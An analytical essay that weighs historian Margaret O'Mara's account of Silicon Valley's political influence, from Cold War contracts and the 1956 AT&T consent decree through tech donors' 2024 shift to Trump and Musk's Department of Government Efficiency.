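# Margaret O'Mara on tech leaders' political power, from Washington lobbying to Musk and DOGE

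## How the tech industry came to Washington, in O'Mara's history

Silicon Valley is the name for the technology companies, investors and workers centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. Its dealings with the federal government predate the name. They began with military electronics and research money during the Second World War and the Cold War, and later expanded to taxes, trade, antitrust (law and enforcement against monopoly and anticompetitive conduct) and artificial intelligence. For decades few people thought of the industry as a political force. By the mid-2020s it had one of the largest lobbies in Washington, and several tech leaders (founders, executives and investors) had become political figures themselves. Journalists often ask the historian Margaret O'Mara how that happened.

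O'Mara holds a chair in American history at the University of Washington and wrote *The Code: Silicon Valley and the Remaking of America* (2019). In *Investigating Technology and the Remaking of America*, an interview with History News Network, she describes growing up in Little Rock while Bill Clinton was governor of Arkansas and joining his 1992 presidential campaign in the mail room, where she ran the machine that reproduced his signature. She went on to economic policy in the Clinton White House, then to the Department of Health and Human Services, then back to the White House to work for Vice President Al Gore, "but not on tech policy". She worked for Gore on a programme of tax breaks and other aid for poor urban neighbourhoods, and had no part in the administration's courting of Silicon Valley. She left for a doctorate in history at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2019 to 2021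 she was a contributing opinion writer for the New York Times, according to *Essays, articles, & op-eds*, a list of her writing.

### Help that was easy to miss

O'Mara argues in *The Code* that the government was present in the tech industry all along, in a form that made it easy to overlook. People in the industry tend to attribute its success to the government's absence.

During the Cold War, Washington spent more on research and development than ever before, but O'Mara told the politics site Good Authority in 2019 that how it spent the money mattered more than how much. Private contractors and universities competed for the funds, and Stanford rebuilt its engineering programmes to win them. Lockheed moved its missile and space division to Sunnyvale, hired thousands of engineers and remained Silicon Valley's biggest employer through the 1980s. Hardly anyone wrote about it because nearly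 all its work there was secret.

O'Mara's best example of how federal money helped build the tech industry is Fairchild Semiconductor, which people in Silicon Valley remember as the ancestor of every venture-backed start-up. In 1957, eight engineers left a difficult boss and found outside money to set up Fairchild as a rival firm. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Washington suddenly needed small, light, powerful electronics for rockets. In Scholars Strategy Network's *The Past and Future of Big Tech*, O'Mara says government contracts made up the vast majority of Fairchild's business in its first few years. Big orders from NASA then lowered chip prices enough for ordinary commercial buyers to afford them. Federal money also paid to train people. On the unSILOed Podcast's *Beyond The Myth of Silicon Valley's Origins*, she calls Stanford "a people factory" and argues that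 in computing its graduates, more than its laboratories, produced the companies.

The government also changed investment restrictions and capital gains tax in the 1970s, which freed money for the new venture capital firms, as Hackford (2019) notes in *The Valley and the "Swamp"*, a report of a public conversation between O'Mara and Tom Kalil, who led technology initiatives in the Clinton White House. To founders, this support looked like a customer or a lower tax bill rather than a government programme. In KQED's *The Broligarchy Pt 2*, a podcast episode from April 2025, O'Mara calls the result "collective amnesia", in which people credit their success to government getting out of the way and then fear its return.

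The weak point in O'Mara's argument is how broadly she defines government help, which for her includes lower taxes and lighter regulation. A libertarian founder would describe the same tax cut as government getting out of the way, and historical records can't settle which description is right. O'Mara partly concedes this when asked about founders who say they flourished because nobody micromanaged them, agreeing that it is true as far as it goes. Kalil adds that companies still had to risk their own money to turn chips into products people wanted. O'Mara doesn't dispute that either, since she is interested in the mixture of public and private. Her thesis is hardest to dispute where the government was a paying customer, and weaker where it helped by leaving companies alone.

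### The transistor and the 1956 decree

Besides crediting contracts and tax cuts, O'Mara makes the bolder claim that a government lawsuit against a technology company helped create Silicon Valley. Her evidence is the transistor, the tiny switch and amplifier at the core of every microchip.

Physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. In January 1949 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit to split AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a binding settlement approved by the court. AT&T stayed whole, but it had to license its existing patents free to nearly anyone who asked, license later ones at reasonable rates, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. New chip firms could now use the most advanced technology in the field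 without paying for it. O'Mara told KQED that "we would not have silicon in the Valley" without the free licensing requirement.

The dates don't fit this well, because Bell was already licensing the transistor in 1952, before the decree. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a nine-day symposium that April at which Bell taught representatives of almost 40 companies how to make the device. More than 30 firms then bought licences for $25,000 each, as an advance against future royalties. Randy Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, puts the start of licensing in 1951, in a 2024 talk published by ProMarket. He also cites a newspaper report from May 1955, still before the decree, that roughly 18 companies were making transistors by the million.

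O'Mara was more careful with the chronology in a Washington Post essay of July 2019, reprinted by the Sun Journal (2019). In that account, the threat of a breakup first led AT&T to cut its licence prices, and several members of the transistor team left for other companies or started their own, including William Shockley, who went to Palo Alto. The 1956 decree then expanded an opportunity that already existed. Even so, she presents Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, as crediting the decree with letting the chip business "really get started". *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) quotes Moore at greater length, and there he credits the 1949 suit.

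Economists can partly answer whether the suit or the settlement was responsible, and Watzinger and colleagues have the best evidence on the settlement. The decree made 7,820 patents free to use, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. A new patent has to cite the older ones it builds on, even when those are free to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. The economists matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the suit to 70,180 patents from other companies with the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. They compared how citations to the two groups changed between 1949–1954 and 1955–1960. If the matching is good, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the decree.

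Citations by other companies to the Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 extra citations in five years. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase, with their citations rising by 32%, against about 6% for large, old firms. The increase began in 1955, a year early, which makes sense because AT&T had offered compulsory licensing as a settlement in May 1954. Telephone equipment, the market the suit was about, saw no increase. Bell's operating companies went on buying from Western Electric, so free patents were of little use to other manufacturers, who had nobody to sell to. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by the same four economists, reports a lasting rise in innovation, again only outside telecommunications.

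This supports O'Mara's general claim, because forcing a giant to share its inventions did help small firms. It supports less well a side argument in her essay, where she lists telecom equipment among the fields that compulsory licensing helped to open while AT&T was still whole. She also credits later court decisions that let customers attach other companies' equipment to AT&T's lines, and those decisions seem the more likely reason that field opened.

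The result for the transistor is different. Nagler and colleagues, three of the four economists behind the decree study, ran a similar comparison on 72 patents from the Bell transistor group. Citations rose by around 135% relative to matched patents after the 1952 symposium, but did not rise further when the decree cut royalties to zero in 1956. Access mattered more than royalties, and firms already had access by then. The 135% figure calls for some caution because no other patent of the period is closely comparable to the transistor and the licence came bundled with training. The 2017 working paper, which defined the transistor group more broadly, put the rise at 52%. In both papers, however, citations stayed flat after 1956, which is the result that bears on O'Mara's claim.

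So the short version, that the decree brought the silicon industry to the Valley, does not hold up. The version that starts in 1949 may be right, depending on why Bell chose to license so freely in 1952.

The economist Richard Langlois argues in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that antitrust had little to do with Bell's decision to share the transistor, and that the decree merely formalized what AT&T was already doing. Bell Labs was funded by a fee built into telephone rates, so it had no great need of patent income, and AT&T bought so much electronics that it stood to gain from other people's improvements. Langlois quotes an AT&T vice president who said of the transistor that "we couldn't keep it to ourselves". Picker adds that Bell's military contracts obliged it to share the technology. But commentators at the time read the generous terms as an attempt to appease the authorities while the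 antitrust case was pending, and Watzinger and colleagues think Bell would probably have been less accommodating without the case. They also admit that the records do not make Bell's reasons clear.

Langlois is persuasive about the transistor but much less so about the rest of Bell's patents. Before the decree, Bell charged other companies between 1% and 6% of the sale price, with lower rates for firms that had patents to trade, which start-ups usually lacked. If the decree had only formalised existing policy, it is hard to see why start-ups' citations jumped by a third once the terms were known. No firm conclusion about 1952 is possible, because the motives overlap and nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the suit.

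Silicon reached Palo Alto because Shockley went there to start his company, and O'Mara says he chose it because it was his hometown. Cheap patents cannot explain why the industry settled there, since Texas Instruments gave the first public demonstration of a silicon transistor, in 1954.

### From Reagan's Washington to Obama's

American chipmakers had grown with the help of these patents and contracts, but in the early 1980s they were losing to Japanese competitors. A group of chief executives flew to Washington to lobby for changes in trade policy. They lobbied in person, one meeting at a time, and O'Mara told History News Network that this was part of their power.

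Tech leaders' natural home then was the Republican Party, which offered low taxes and was friendly to business. Ronald Reagan had brought enough Californians to Washington that someone there could usually speak for the semiconductor industry. The ties predated Reagan's presidency. Hackford points to David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, who served in Republican administrations. Robert Noyce of Intel instead headed the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied both parties, arguing that microchips were vital to the economy and national security.

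By the 1990s Silicon Valley had shifted toward the Democrats. On KQED, O'Mara attributed this to the growing prominence of social conservatism among Republicans and to Clinton and Gore presenting themselves as centrists who liked business, especially internet business. Kalil puts more emphasis on Republican neglect. He recalls that an economic official under George H. W. Bush supposedly asked what the difference was between computer chips and potato chips, which infuriated Republican chipmakers. Kalil describes the industry as "aggressively bipartisan", ready to court the other party whenever its own stopped paying attention. The two explanations are compatible, but they predict different things. A shift driven by culture should have lasted as long as the parties' cultures stayed the same, while one driven by attention would have left the Valley open to whichever party courted it next.

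Gore had earned some of the goodwill as a senator by sponsoring legislation that gave the internet the capacity to grow into a commercial network. But O'Mara also names Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House from 1995, as an enthusiast. She describes the decade as a "bipartisan love affair" with tech, in which leaving internet companies alone was one of the few things the parties agreed on.

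Washington and the tech industry stayed close under Barack Obama. O'Mara likes to recall his visit to Facebook in April 2011 for a town hall with Mark Zuckerberg, when the main suspense beforehand was over who would wear a suit and who would wear a hoodie. Both wore suits, then took off their ties. She says people still thought of social media as more or less a good thing. KQED's host, Morgan Sung, adds that regulation stayed minimal throughout Obama's eight years.

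Tech leaders shifted from the Republicans to the Democrats, then partly back after the Biden administration took a tougher line on antitrust. O'Mara told the Scholars Strategy Network that for about forty years, starting with Reagan and continuing through Clinton and Obama, both parties gave private business wide latitude to grow and regulate itself. Her account suggests that tech leaders could change parties without giving up much in policy.

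There is less evidence for the early part of this story than for the transistor. O'Mara has said that she found almost nothing in the archives about executives' lobbying trips, so she interviewed former politicians and participants and read stacks of old business magazines. This is a sensible way to find out who met whom, but it is less reliable for judging what the meetings achieved, because people who lobbied for a policy tend to remember that it worked.

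### The lobby

Lobbying means paid efforts to influence lawmakers and officials, as distinct from giving money to election campaigns. O'Mara traces the tech industry's fight for tax breaks and regulatory fixes to the 1970s, around the time Silicon Valley got its name, but the scale of its lobbying is new. *Tech's Big Money Campaign is Getting Pushback* (2024), the Center for Humane Technology's notes to an August 2024 podcast episode with O'Mara and the journalist Brody Mullins, ranks tech as the second-biggest lobbying power in Washington and adds that this was not so ten years earlier. The ranking is the programme's own, not O'Mara's finding. The notes give no total and do not define tech, and the ranking could change considerably depending on whether phone companies, chipmakers and social networks are all included.

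The notes give figures for only one company, AT&T, as a correction to Mullins, who had spoken on the programme of a "hundred million dollar" lobbying budget in 2006 and 2007. The producers could not verify that budget. According to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, AT&T spent $27.4 million on lobbying in 2006 and $16.5 million in 2007. Using Mullins's figure as the starting point would make the tech lobby's later growth look much smaller than it was.

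AT&T had lobbied Washington half a century earlier, when it pressed the Eisenhower administration to drop the 1949 antitrust suit. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, argued on the company's behalf. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the attorney general invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent back a list in 1954 whose only major concession was the compulsory licensing of patents.

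## Why some tech leaders moved to Trump in 2024

In September 2020 Donald Trump's campaign responded to a CNN (2020) tally of donations from Google, Facebook, Apple and Amazon employees by complaining that the "Silicon Valley Mafia" was in Joe Biden's pocket. Four years later some of the industry's best-known figures supported Trump. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) names three prominent donors who had publicly backed him by mid-July: Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, the investor Marc Andreessen and the entrepreneur David Sacks. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the future of their business was "literally at stake", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*.

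O'Mara explained the shift to KQED in April 2025, beginning with the Biden administration. After decades of loose enforcement, she said, Biden's officials returned to the kind of antitrust policy the country had fifty years earlier. They also supported union drives at some tech companies, and the White House said tech had grown too big. When the host asked whether the move to the right was purely about business or was ideological, O'Mara said it was both, "and it's all bound up together".

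O'Mara says that much of what binds the tech leaders who moved to Trump is resentment. They felt they had built products people could not stop using, and that politicians who did not understand those products were trying to regulate them. O'Mara partly agrees, since members of Congress have shown deep ignorance of technology many times. The leaders were also angry with their employees, who seemed to them more interested in causes than in building the next great thing. O'Mara does not extend this account to the whole industry, since those who changed sides were a "handful" of powerful and very vocal leaders.

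Of these explanations, antitrust fits the 2024 endorsements least well. Tech Policy Press' *Tech's love affair with Trump grows stronger by the day* points out that the big companies facing federal antitrust cases were Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Their chief executives did not endorse Trump before the election, and Musk and Andreessen, who did, were not the targets of those cases. Trump's first administration had also brought the cases against Google and Facebook in late 2020, so he was an odd choice for anyone whose main worry was antitrust.

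Other kinds of regulation mattered more to Andreessen's firm. In *Silicon Valley's shift from blue to red is a mirage*, Markoff and Siegel count more than 150 cryptocurrency-related companies and more than 100 AI companies in which the firm had stakes. FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025), which presents a Washington Post analysis of giving by the 100 richest Americans, describes Republicans wooing tech leaders by embracing cryptocurrency and promising to limit AI regulation. O'Mara says more about how the Democrats lost these leaders than about how the Republicans won them over. Kalil's picture of an industry that drifts toward whichever party pays attention to it is a better fit for how the Republicans won them.

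Jacob Silverman's book *Gilded Rage* adds a cause that O'Mara leaves out. According to a review in Compact, Silverman argues that near-zero interest rates gave venture capital firms plenty of cash during the 2010s, and that when inflation brought those rates to an end, tech leaders turned to shaping government policy in their favor instead. O'Mara could accept this as one more reason for tech leaders to protect their businesses. It also helps explain the timing, because antitrust and union policy alone do not explain why investors felt so threatened.

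### Andreessen's manifesto

The ideology O'Mara means is techno-optimism, the belief that technology is good in itself and that more of it will improve things, even if it does some damage on the way. She sees it as the consistent element in these leaders' politics, usually combined with a suspicion of government bureaucracy. She and KQED's host discussed *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay Andreessen posted in October 2023, nine months before he endorsed Trump. Andreessen (2023) writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing down AI will cost lives and is therefore "a form of murder".

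He also lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He considers sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management and "trust and safety" (the industry's name for policing harmful content) part of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. His other enemies include central planning, bureaucracy, credentialed experts in their ivory tower, and the precautionary principle, which he blames for holding back nuclear power. He also lists monopolies and cartels, which makes it harder to read the essay as a protest against antitrust.

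O'Mara told KQED that Andreessen was also blaming diversity programmes, pressure from employees and union drives, though he names neither diversity programmes nor unions. Her interpretation is reasonable, since "anti-merit" probably refers to diversity hiring and "stakeholder capitalism" covers much of what activist employees were asking for. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says some of its followers are on the left. He also claims to reject resentment, the emotion central to O'Mara's account, and attributes it to his opponents.

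The manifesto is good evidence of what Andreessen believed before he changed parties, but much weaker evidence of what Musk or anyone else believed. It also can't explain the choice of Trump by itself, because a reader could agree with nearly all of it and still vote for a Democrat who liked technology, as Andreessen had done for most of his career.

### The deal and the employees

Andreessen gave his own explanation to the Hoover Institution in January 2025. He said that when he arrived in California in the 1990s, everyone in the industry assumed there was an unspoken "Deal". Under this Deal, an entrepreneur could build a company, create jobs and get rich, then give the money to charity and be admired for all of it. The government supported entrepreneurs and even intervened when a foreign country caused trouble. On those terms, Andreessen supported every Democratic presidential candidate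 from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, except in 2012, when he backed Mitt Romney.

Andreessen dates the collapse to 2013. He thinks the Iraq War and the financial crisis radicalised young graduates, who then joined the social media companies and won over older colleagues. He sat on Facebook's board and had invested in Twitter, and he says he was present at some of these companies when people first tried to define hate speech and misinformation. He considers those meetings the start of a slide into political censorship.

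Andreessen's explanation is more than a personal excuse, because another venture capitalist who didn't back Trump shares part of it. Paul Graham urged moderates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, but Benton Institute's *Two titans explain why Silicon Valley veered right* says he agrees with Andreessen that progressive norms hit Silicon Valley especially hard. Graham is also evidence against the theory, since he shared the grievance and still backed Harris. And if the deal broke in 2013, Andreessen took a long time to leave the Democrats. He supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, says he began to wonder what was going on by 2018 or 2019, and calls the four years after 2020 "completely insane", so even by his own account the final push came under Biden.

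Nearly all of this is consistent with O'Mara's account. She too describes employee activism as growing over the past decade to a scale the industry had never seen. The two disagree about who was at fault.

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder and a union member, argues in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that tech leaders turned right because they wanted more power over their workers, as business elites always have. During Trump's first term, engineers who were expensive to replace used their leverage to fight sexism at work and to refuse projects for the military and immigration enforcement. Some walked out or joined unions. Executives responded by restricting company-wide meetings and open chat channels. Musk went furthest, buying Twitter, firing the trust-and-safety teams and making the remaining employees return to the office after his layoffs.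 Schneider thinks this let other chief executives cut jobs and still look moderate.

Schneider's argument is strongest on what Trump offered. Trump was ready to spend billions on AI weapons and immigration crackdowns, the kind of work that tech employees had refused to do. Executives who wanted those contracts had reason to want both a friendly president and a quieter workforce.

It is less clear that tech leaders needed Trump to get a quieter workforce. Musk took over Twitter in 2022, and he and other executives carried out their mass layoffs while Biden was president. If labour were the whole explanation, one would also expect the bosses with the most restive employees to have moved first. Google had an organised union, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, appeared beside Trump only after the election, while Andreessen, who moved early, runs an investment firm that employs few engineers.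 Schneider's evidence fits O'Mara's account, which already includes union drives and activist employees among the causes, but his claim that control of labour was the real reason and the others were incidental does not.

O'Mara argues that business, ideology and resentment were all intertwined. Her account benefits a lot from this breadth, but it also makes the account hard to disprove. A counterexample would be a tech leader who moved to Trump for other reasons, or who moved well before Biden gave any of them cause.

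### Peter Thiel and the break before Biden

In *How liberals lost tech*, Jordan McGillis (2026), who writes about industrial policy, argues that the usual liberal story, that Biden drove tech away, leaves out people for whom populism was "the whole point". His main example is Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who met Trump at Trump Tower with other technology executives in December 2016. In a January 2020 email, a year before Biden took office, Thiel wrote of a "broken generational compact". McGillis explains this as a belief that baby boomers had done well for themselves and left younger people excluded, both in tech and elsewhere.

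O'Mara's explanation does not apply to Thiel. His break came before Biden's antitrust policy, so the policy cannot have caused it. His ideology also differs. The tech leaders O'Mara describes feel that their industry is a success and that outsiders are getting in its way, while Thiel, according to McGillis, counts tech itself among the institutions that have become rigid defenders of the status quo.

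But there were very few people like Thiel. Compact cites a 2017 survey of 600 members of the tech elite in which 8% had voted for Trump in 2016, and it notes that Thiel stayed out of the 2024 campaign. McGillis also concedes that Andreessen and Horowitz probably did leave the Democrats over Biden's policies. He identifies an older, more committed group that O'Mara overlooks, and it may outlast the converts of 2024, some of whom were reportedly embarrassed after a year of Trump's second term. But that group already existed in 2016 and 2020, when the industry's money went overwhelmingly to Democrats, so it doesn't explain what changed in 2024.

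### Votes and donations

John Markoff, who covered Silicon Valley for the New York Times for 29 years, and Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View, deny that the Valley moved at all. They add up the 2024 vote in seven of its richest towns and get 76.2% for Harris and 20.1% for Trump. In Atherton, where Andreessen had owned a mansion, it was 71% to 27%. Many executives and investors live in these towns, as well as engineers, which makes the result more striking. But Markoff and Siegel do not compare it with 2020, so they show that these towns were still heavily Democratic but not whether they had become less so.

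Employees' donations show the same pattern. Kaohoon International's *US Tech Workers Favor Harris as Donations Show Clear Separation* reports that by September 2024, people at Alphabet, Google's parent, had given Harris $2.16 million, almost 40 times as much as they had given Trump. At Meta she had received $835,000 to his $25,000, and at Apple $861,000 to his $44,000. With Amazon and Microsoft included, the total was about $6 million for Harris and a little over $300,000 for Trump, or roughly 18 to 1. In 2016, according to Compact, the industry's employees gave Hillary Clinton $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. Their preference for the Democrat might have weakened somewhat since then, but the two ratios cover different companies and different stretches of a campaign. The 2024 data also include donations from owners and family members, as Reuters' *Workers at several large US tech cos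 overwhelmingly back Harris* (2024) explains, so they don't measure employees' donations alone.

The gap between workers and bosses was widest at Musk's companies. Semafor's *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* found that staff at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in the same election cycle that Musk was funding Trump's campaign. This is consistent with O'Mara's account. Markoff and Siegel also write of a "handful" of tech leaders, and their account is nearly the same as hers.

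Donations can show a different pattern from votes because a few people can supply most of the money. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* reports that 98% of the tech industry's donations went to Democrats in 2020. By late 2025, nearly three-quarters of its political spending was going to Republicans, according to the nonprofit Public Citizen, and nearly half of the total came from Musk. The rest was split about evenly between the parties, which is still far from 98% for Democrats, so Musk did not produce the whole change. The comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different definitions of tech, and the later one includes money given after Trump had won, when giving to Republicans was simply prudent.

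Published figures for Musk's own spending run from $75 million to $351 million, mostly because they stop at different dates. The lowest is Semafor's, from the middle of the campaign. A commonly repeated figure of about $275 million predates the year-end filings. Wright and Leeds-Matthews report in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that Musk disclosed another $11.2 million in those filings, given on 31 December. The best figure to use is OpenSecrets' final count for the 2024 cycle, more than $291 million, which Meyers reports in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*. The New Republic's $351 million appears to include gifts made in 2025.

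About $250 million of Musk's election spending went to America PAC, a super PAC he had set up. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. More than $50 million paid for his million-dollar giveaways, which he used to encourage voter registration. By comparison, Andreessen spent $5.5 million to elect Trump, and Reed Hastings of Netflix, the largest tech donor of 2020, gave Democrats a little over $5 million.

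### The inauguration

At the January 2025 inauguration, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon sat in front of Trump's Cabinet picks in the Capitol Rotunda, while state governors watched from an overflow room, as Branson-Potts reported in *Tech CEOs feature prominently at Trump inauguration*. Pichai and Tim Cook of Apple were there too. When a columnist asked O'Mara for a precedent, she said the Gilded Age had "a similar concentration of capital and power" in men like Rockefeller and Carnegie, "but they weren't on the dais of the inauguration" (*The rise of Silicon Valley*, The Star, reprinted from the Los Angeles Times). She made the same point to KQED and called the display "really unusual".

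This is sound as a statement about display, but it is weak evidence of how much influence anyone had, since past magnates did not need a seat on the platform to get a hearing. Straight Arrow News' *Silicon Valley leans historically left, so why the sudden shift* notes that Theodore Roosevelt's running mate in 1904 had been a railroad lawyer, and that the oil tycoon Harry Sinclair gave $160,000 to Warren Harding's campaign in 1920. The Los Angeles Times columnist wondered whether the tech leaders were showing off their power or Trump was showing that he had made them submit to him, and concluded "maybe both".

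The timing of their support suggests that tech leaders had different reasons for backing Trump. Anna Massoglia, who researches political influence, told Straight Arrow News that Trump's early tech backers were mostly newcomers to political giving, with Musk as the chief example, and that the famous chief executives started giving once it was clear Trump was returning to the White House. Musk had helped Trump win and was about to start work in the government. Amazon and Meta had each given $1 million to the inauguration, a small sum for either company. On inauguration day, both were defendants in federal antitrust cases, as were Google and Apple.

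## Musk and DOGE

On the day of his inauguration, Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting effort under Musk that was not a cabinet department. The order renamed the U.S. Digital Service, an Obama-era office of technologists, as the U.S. DOGE Service, and put a temporary organisation inside it that would end on 4 July 2026. Bogardus and Waldman (2026) recount in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* that Trump named Musk and the former presidential candidate Vivek Ramaswamy as co-leaders, and that Ramaswamy left almost immediately. Musk left at the end of May 2025, after the 130 days that his status as a special government employee allowed.

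Musk said one of DOGE's biggest functions was "just making sure that the presidential executive orders are actually carried out", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Musk, an unprecedented blend of political and financial power*. In *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (2026), Don Moynihan, who studies public administration, thinks DOGE was much more powerful than that, and more important in its first months than any Cabinet official. Career staff often did not know whether Trump's appointees or DOGE's aides, some of them too young to have a degree, were running their agencies.

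### Silicon Valley's attitude to government

While Musk was still in charge of DOGE, O'Mara told the Los Angeles Times columnist Mark Barabak that she saw the tech industry's core beliefs very much at work there (Barabak 2025, *Musk brought Silicon Valley mindset to Trump's Washington*). These include techno-optimism, which accepts "some collateral damage along the way", a drive to move and grow fast, and a reliance on personal relationships, such as the one between Trump and Musk, his biggest donor. O'Mara considers both men masters of "the modern attention economy", with "a kind of shamelessness" that helps them in business and politics.

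O'Mara also says many people in Silicon Valley believe that because no market disciplines government, it "is, by definition, stodgy and inefficient and wasteful and corrupt", and that smart people go into business instead. In the text that Gulf Today reprinted, Barabak adds that this mentality explains much of Musk's "meat-ax approach". O'Mara is not quoted as saying how much of DOGE it caused.

Musk brought methods from the tech industry with him. Axios' *Government efficiency, Musk-style* (2024) reported just after the election that many of Trump's supporters in tech saw Musk's takeover of Twitter as a model for reshaping the government. In January 2025, more than 2 million federal workers received an email offering them paid leave if they agreed to quit later in the year. Musk had sent Twitter's staff a similar "Fork in the Road" message in 2022.

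Musk's methods do not reflect the beliefs of the whole tech industry, though. Benton Institute's *'The Terror Is Real'* describes many people in tech who thought his work in Washington was dangerous. O'Mara allows for such differences, telling KQED that Silicon Valley has "always contained multitudes". She was less accurate about Musk's reputation. Vox (2022) reported her view that his erratic decisions were at last overturning the myth of individual genius that had long supported him, but two years later he was preparing to reorganise the federal government.

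O'Mara told KQED that suspicion of government in the Valley ranges from wanting the state out of the way as far as possible to thinking "the government needs our help" and wanting to improve it with the methods that built the industry's products. The wish to escape government is clearest in start-up cities such as Próspera in Honduras, which Thiel and Andreessen have backed. O'Mara said of such projects that "it isn't about a better government" but about building something new that tech leaders control.

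DOGE's treatment of other technologists in government suggests that improving the government was not its main aim, although it took over an office of technologists and Trump promised "more efficiency and less bureaucracy". After the failure of Obama's health insurance website, the government had set up the Digital Service and a unit called 18F, where people from outside government worked on making public services easier to use. By Moynihan's account, the returning Trump administration eliminated both, along with technology teams at Social Security and the tax agency. Anyone who mainly wanted to improve the government with Silicon Valley's methods would have started with the people already doing it. Don Kettl, an emeritus professor of public policy, told Bogardus and Waldman that earlier reforms had tried to improve the government's work, while this one "focused solely on cutting".

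### The dispute over labels

KQED's host asked O'Mara about several names for the movement, starting with technocracy, which is government that relies on nonpartisan experts inside public institutions. O'Mara's example was Franklin Roosevelt's Brains Trust, a group of advisers who believed that government could steer the economy. She said that technocracy is slow, deliberate and loyal to institutions, and that experts of that sort were out of favour with Trump's administration.

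O'Mara didn't think techno-libertarianism fitted either. Techno-libertarians want the state to stay out of technology, markets and private life, and a consistent libertarian has to leave alone even things he dislikes. But the administration had banned certain words from government documents and websites, and had gone after programmes such as the Environmental Protection Agency's work on pollution in poor neighbourhoods. She saw this as "trying to steer U.S. society in a certain way".

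Trump had signed separate orders against diversity programmes, so the word bans may reflect his politics more than they reflect DOGE. The staffing figures are better evidence for O'Mara's point, because they show a pattern of cuts that a libertarian would be unlikely to choose. The hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, shows that the Department of Education lost 45.6% of its staff in 2025, while the Department of Homeland Security, which handles immigration enforcement, lost 0.9%.

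The host also raised techno-fascism, a term the historian Janis Mimura uses to describe authoritarian rule in 1930s Japan and Manchuria that fused state and industry under technical managers. As the host summarised Mimura's book *Planning for Empire*, Japan kept its emperor but technocrats held the real power. They built huge bureaucracies to force industrial development in Manchuria and exploited the colonised population. O'Mara agreed that twentieth-century authoritarian regimes often favoured technologists, and mentioned Nazi Germany's V-2 rocket programme. But according to the host, she is wary of applying the term to the present because the current movement is too hostile to bureaucracy.

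The main argument for the term is that state and industry have fused. Musk directed cuts across the government while owning companies that depended on it for contracts and permits. *Muskism*, a book featured on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, presents him as the pioneer of a capitalism that "fuses technology with political power". The word fascism also still has appeal. Hendrix (2026), in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, interviews the author of a bestseller whose subtitle begins "Silicon Valley Fascism".

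O'Mara's objection is still the better argument about DOGE. The planners Mimura describes governed through bureaucracies they had built, while DOGE mostly dismantled bureaucracies. The technical managers in Manchuria also held power behind a figurehead, whereas Musk clashed with officials and left after four months while Trump remained president.

Techno-optimism, the label O'Mara preferred, explains DOGE's speed, its confidence in outsiders and its willingness to break things. It is much less useful for explaining what the administration cut. The National Science Foundation lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and NASA about a fifth, although both support work that a techno-optimist should want more of. The hostility to credentialed experts in Andreessen's manifesto might justify the cuts at the science foundation, but not those at NASA. Conservatives had wanted to shrink the Department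 of Education long before Musk took up politics. Older Republican priorities probably determined many of the targets, while Musk determined how quickly the cuts were made.

### What DOGE saved

By its own count, DOGE saved $215 billion. It had at one point promised as much as $2 trillion, against a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year. If government were as wasteful as many in Silicon Valley believe, outsiders with presidential backing should have found far more.

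Contracts, grants and leases account for about $110 billion of that. DOGE listed them on a public web page, which GAO audited in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). DOGE said it calculated contract savings by taking the most a contract could cost, including optional extensions, and subtracting what the agency had committed so far. This formula can overstate savings, because an agency may never have planned to spend the maximum. DOGE applied it to only 27.5% of the $61 billion it claimed from contracts. Another $27.4 billion of the claim came from contracts that no agency had terminated.

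One of these was a Defense Department contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. DOGE marked it for termination, then met officials and agreed to leave it in place, but the list still showed $1.7 billion in savings. DOGE also claimed more than $28 million in savings from an Air Force contract for financial systems. The Air Force later gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the same work.

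GAO examined 21 defence and health contracts and found that agencies had taken back $77.8 million. About $50 million came from a single Covid-19 testing contract, for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample isn't representative, so it can't support an overall estimate. GAO also could not verify the method behind 96% of the $49 billion in savings DOGE claimed from grants, and DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

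Overall government spending shows no sign of large savings either. Contract commitments rose from $756 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $793 billion in 2025, and grants also rose. This is only a rough test, because fiscal year 2025 began almost four months before Trump took office and some savings would arrive later.

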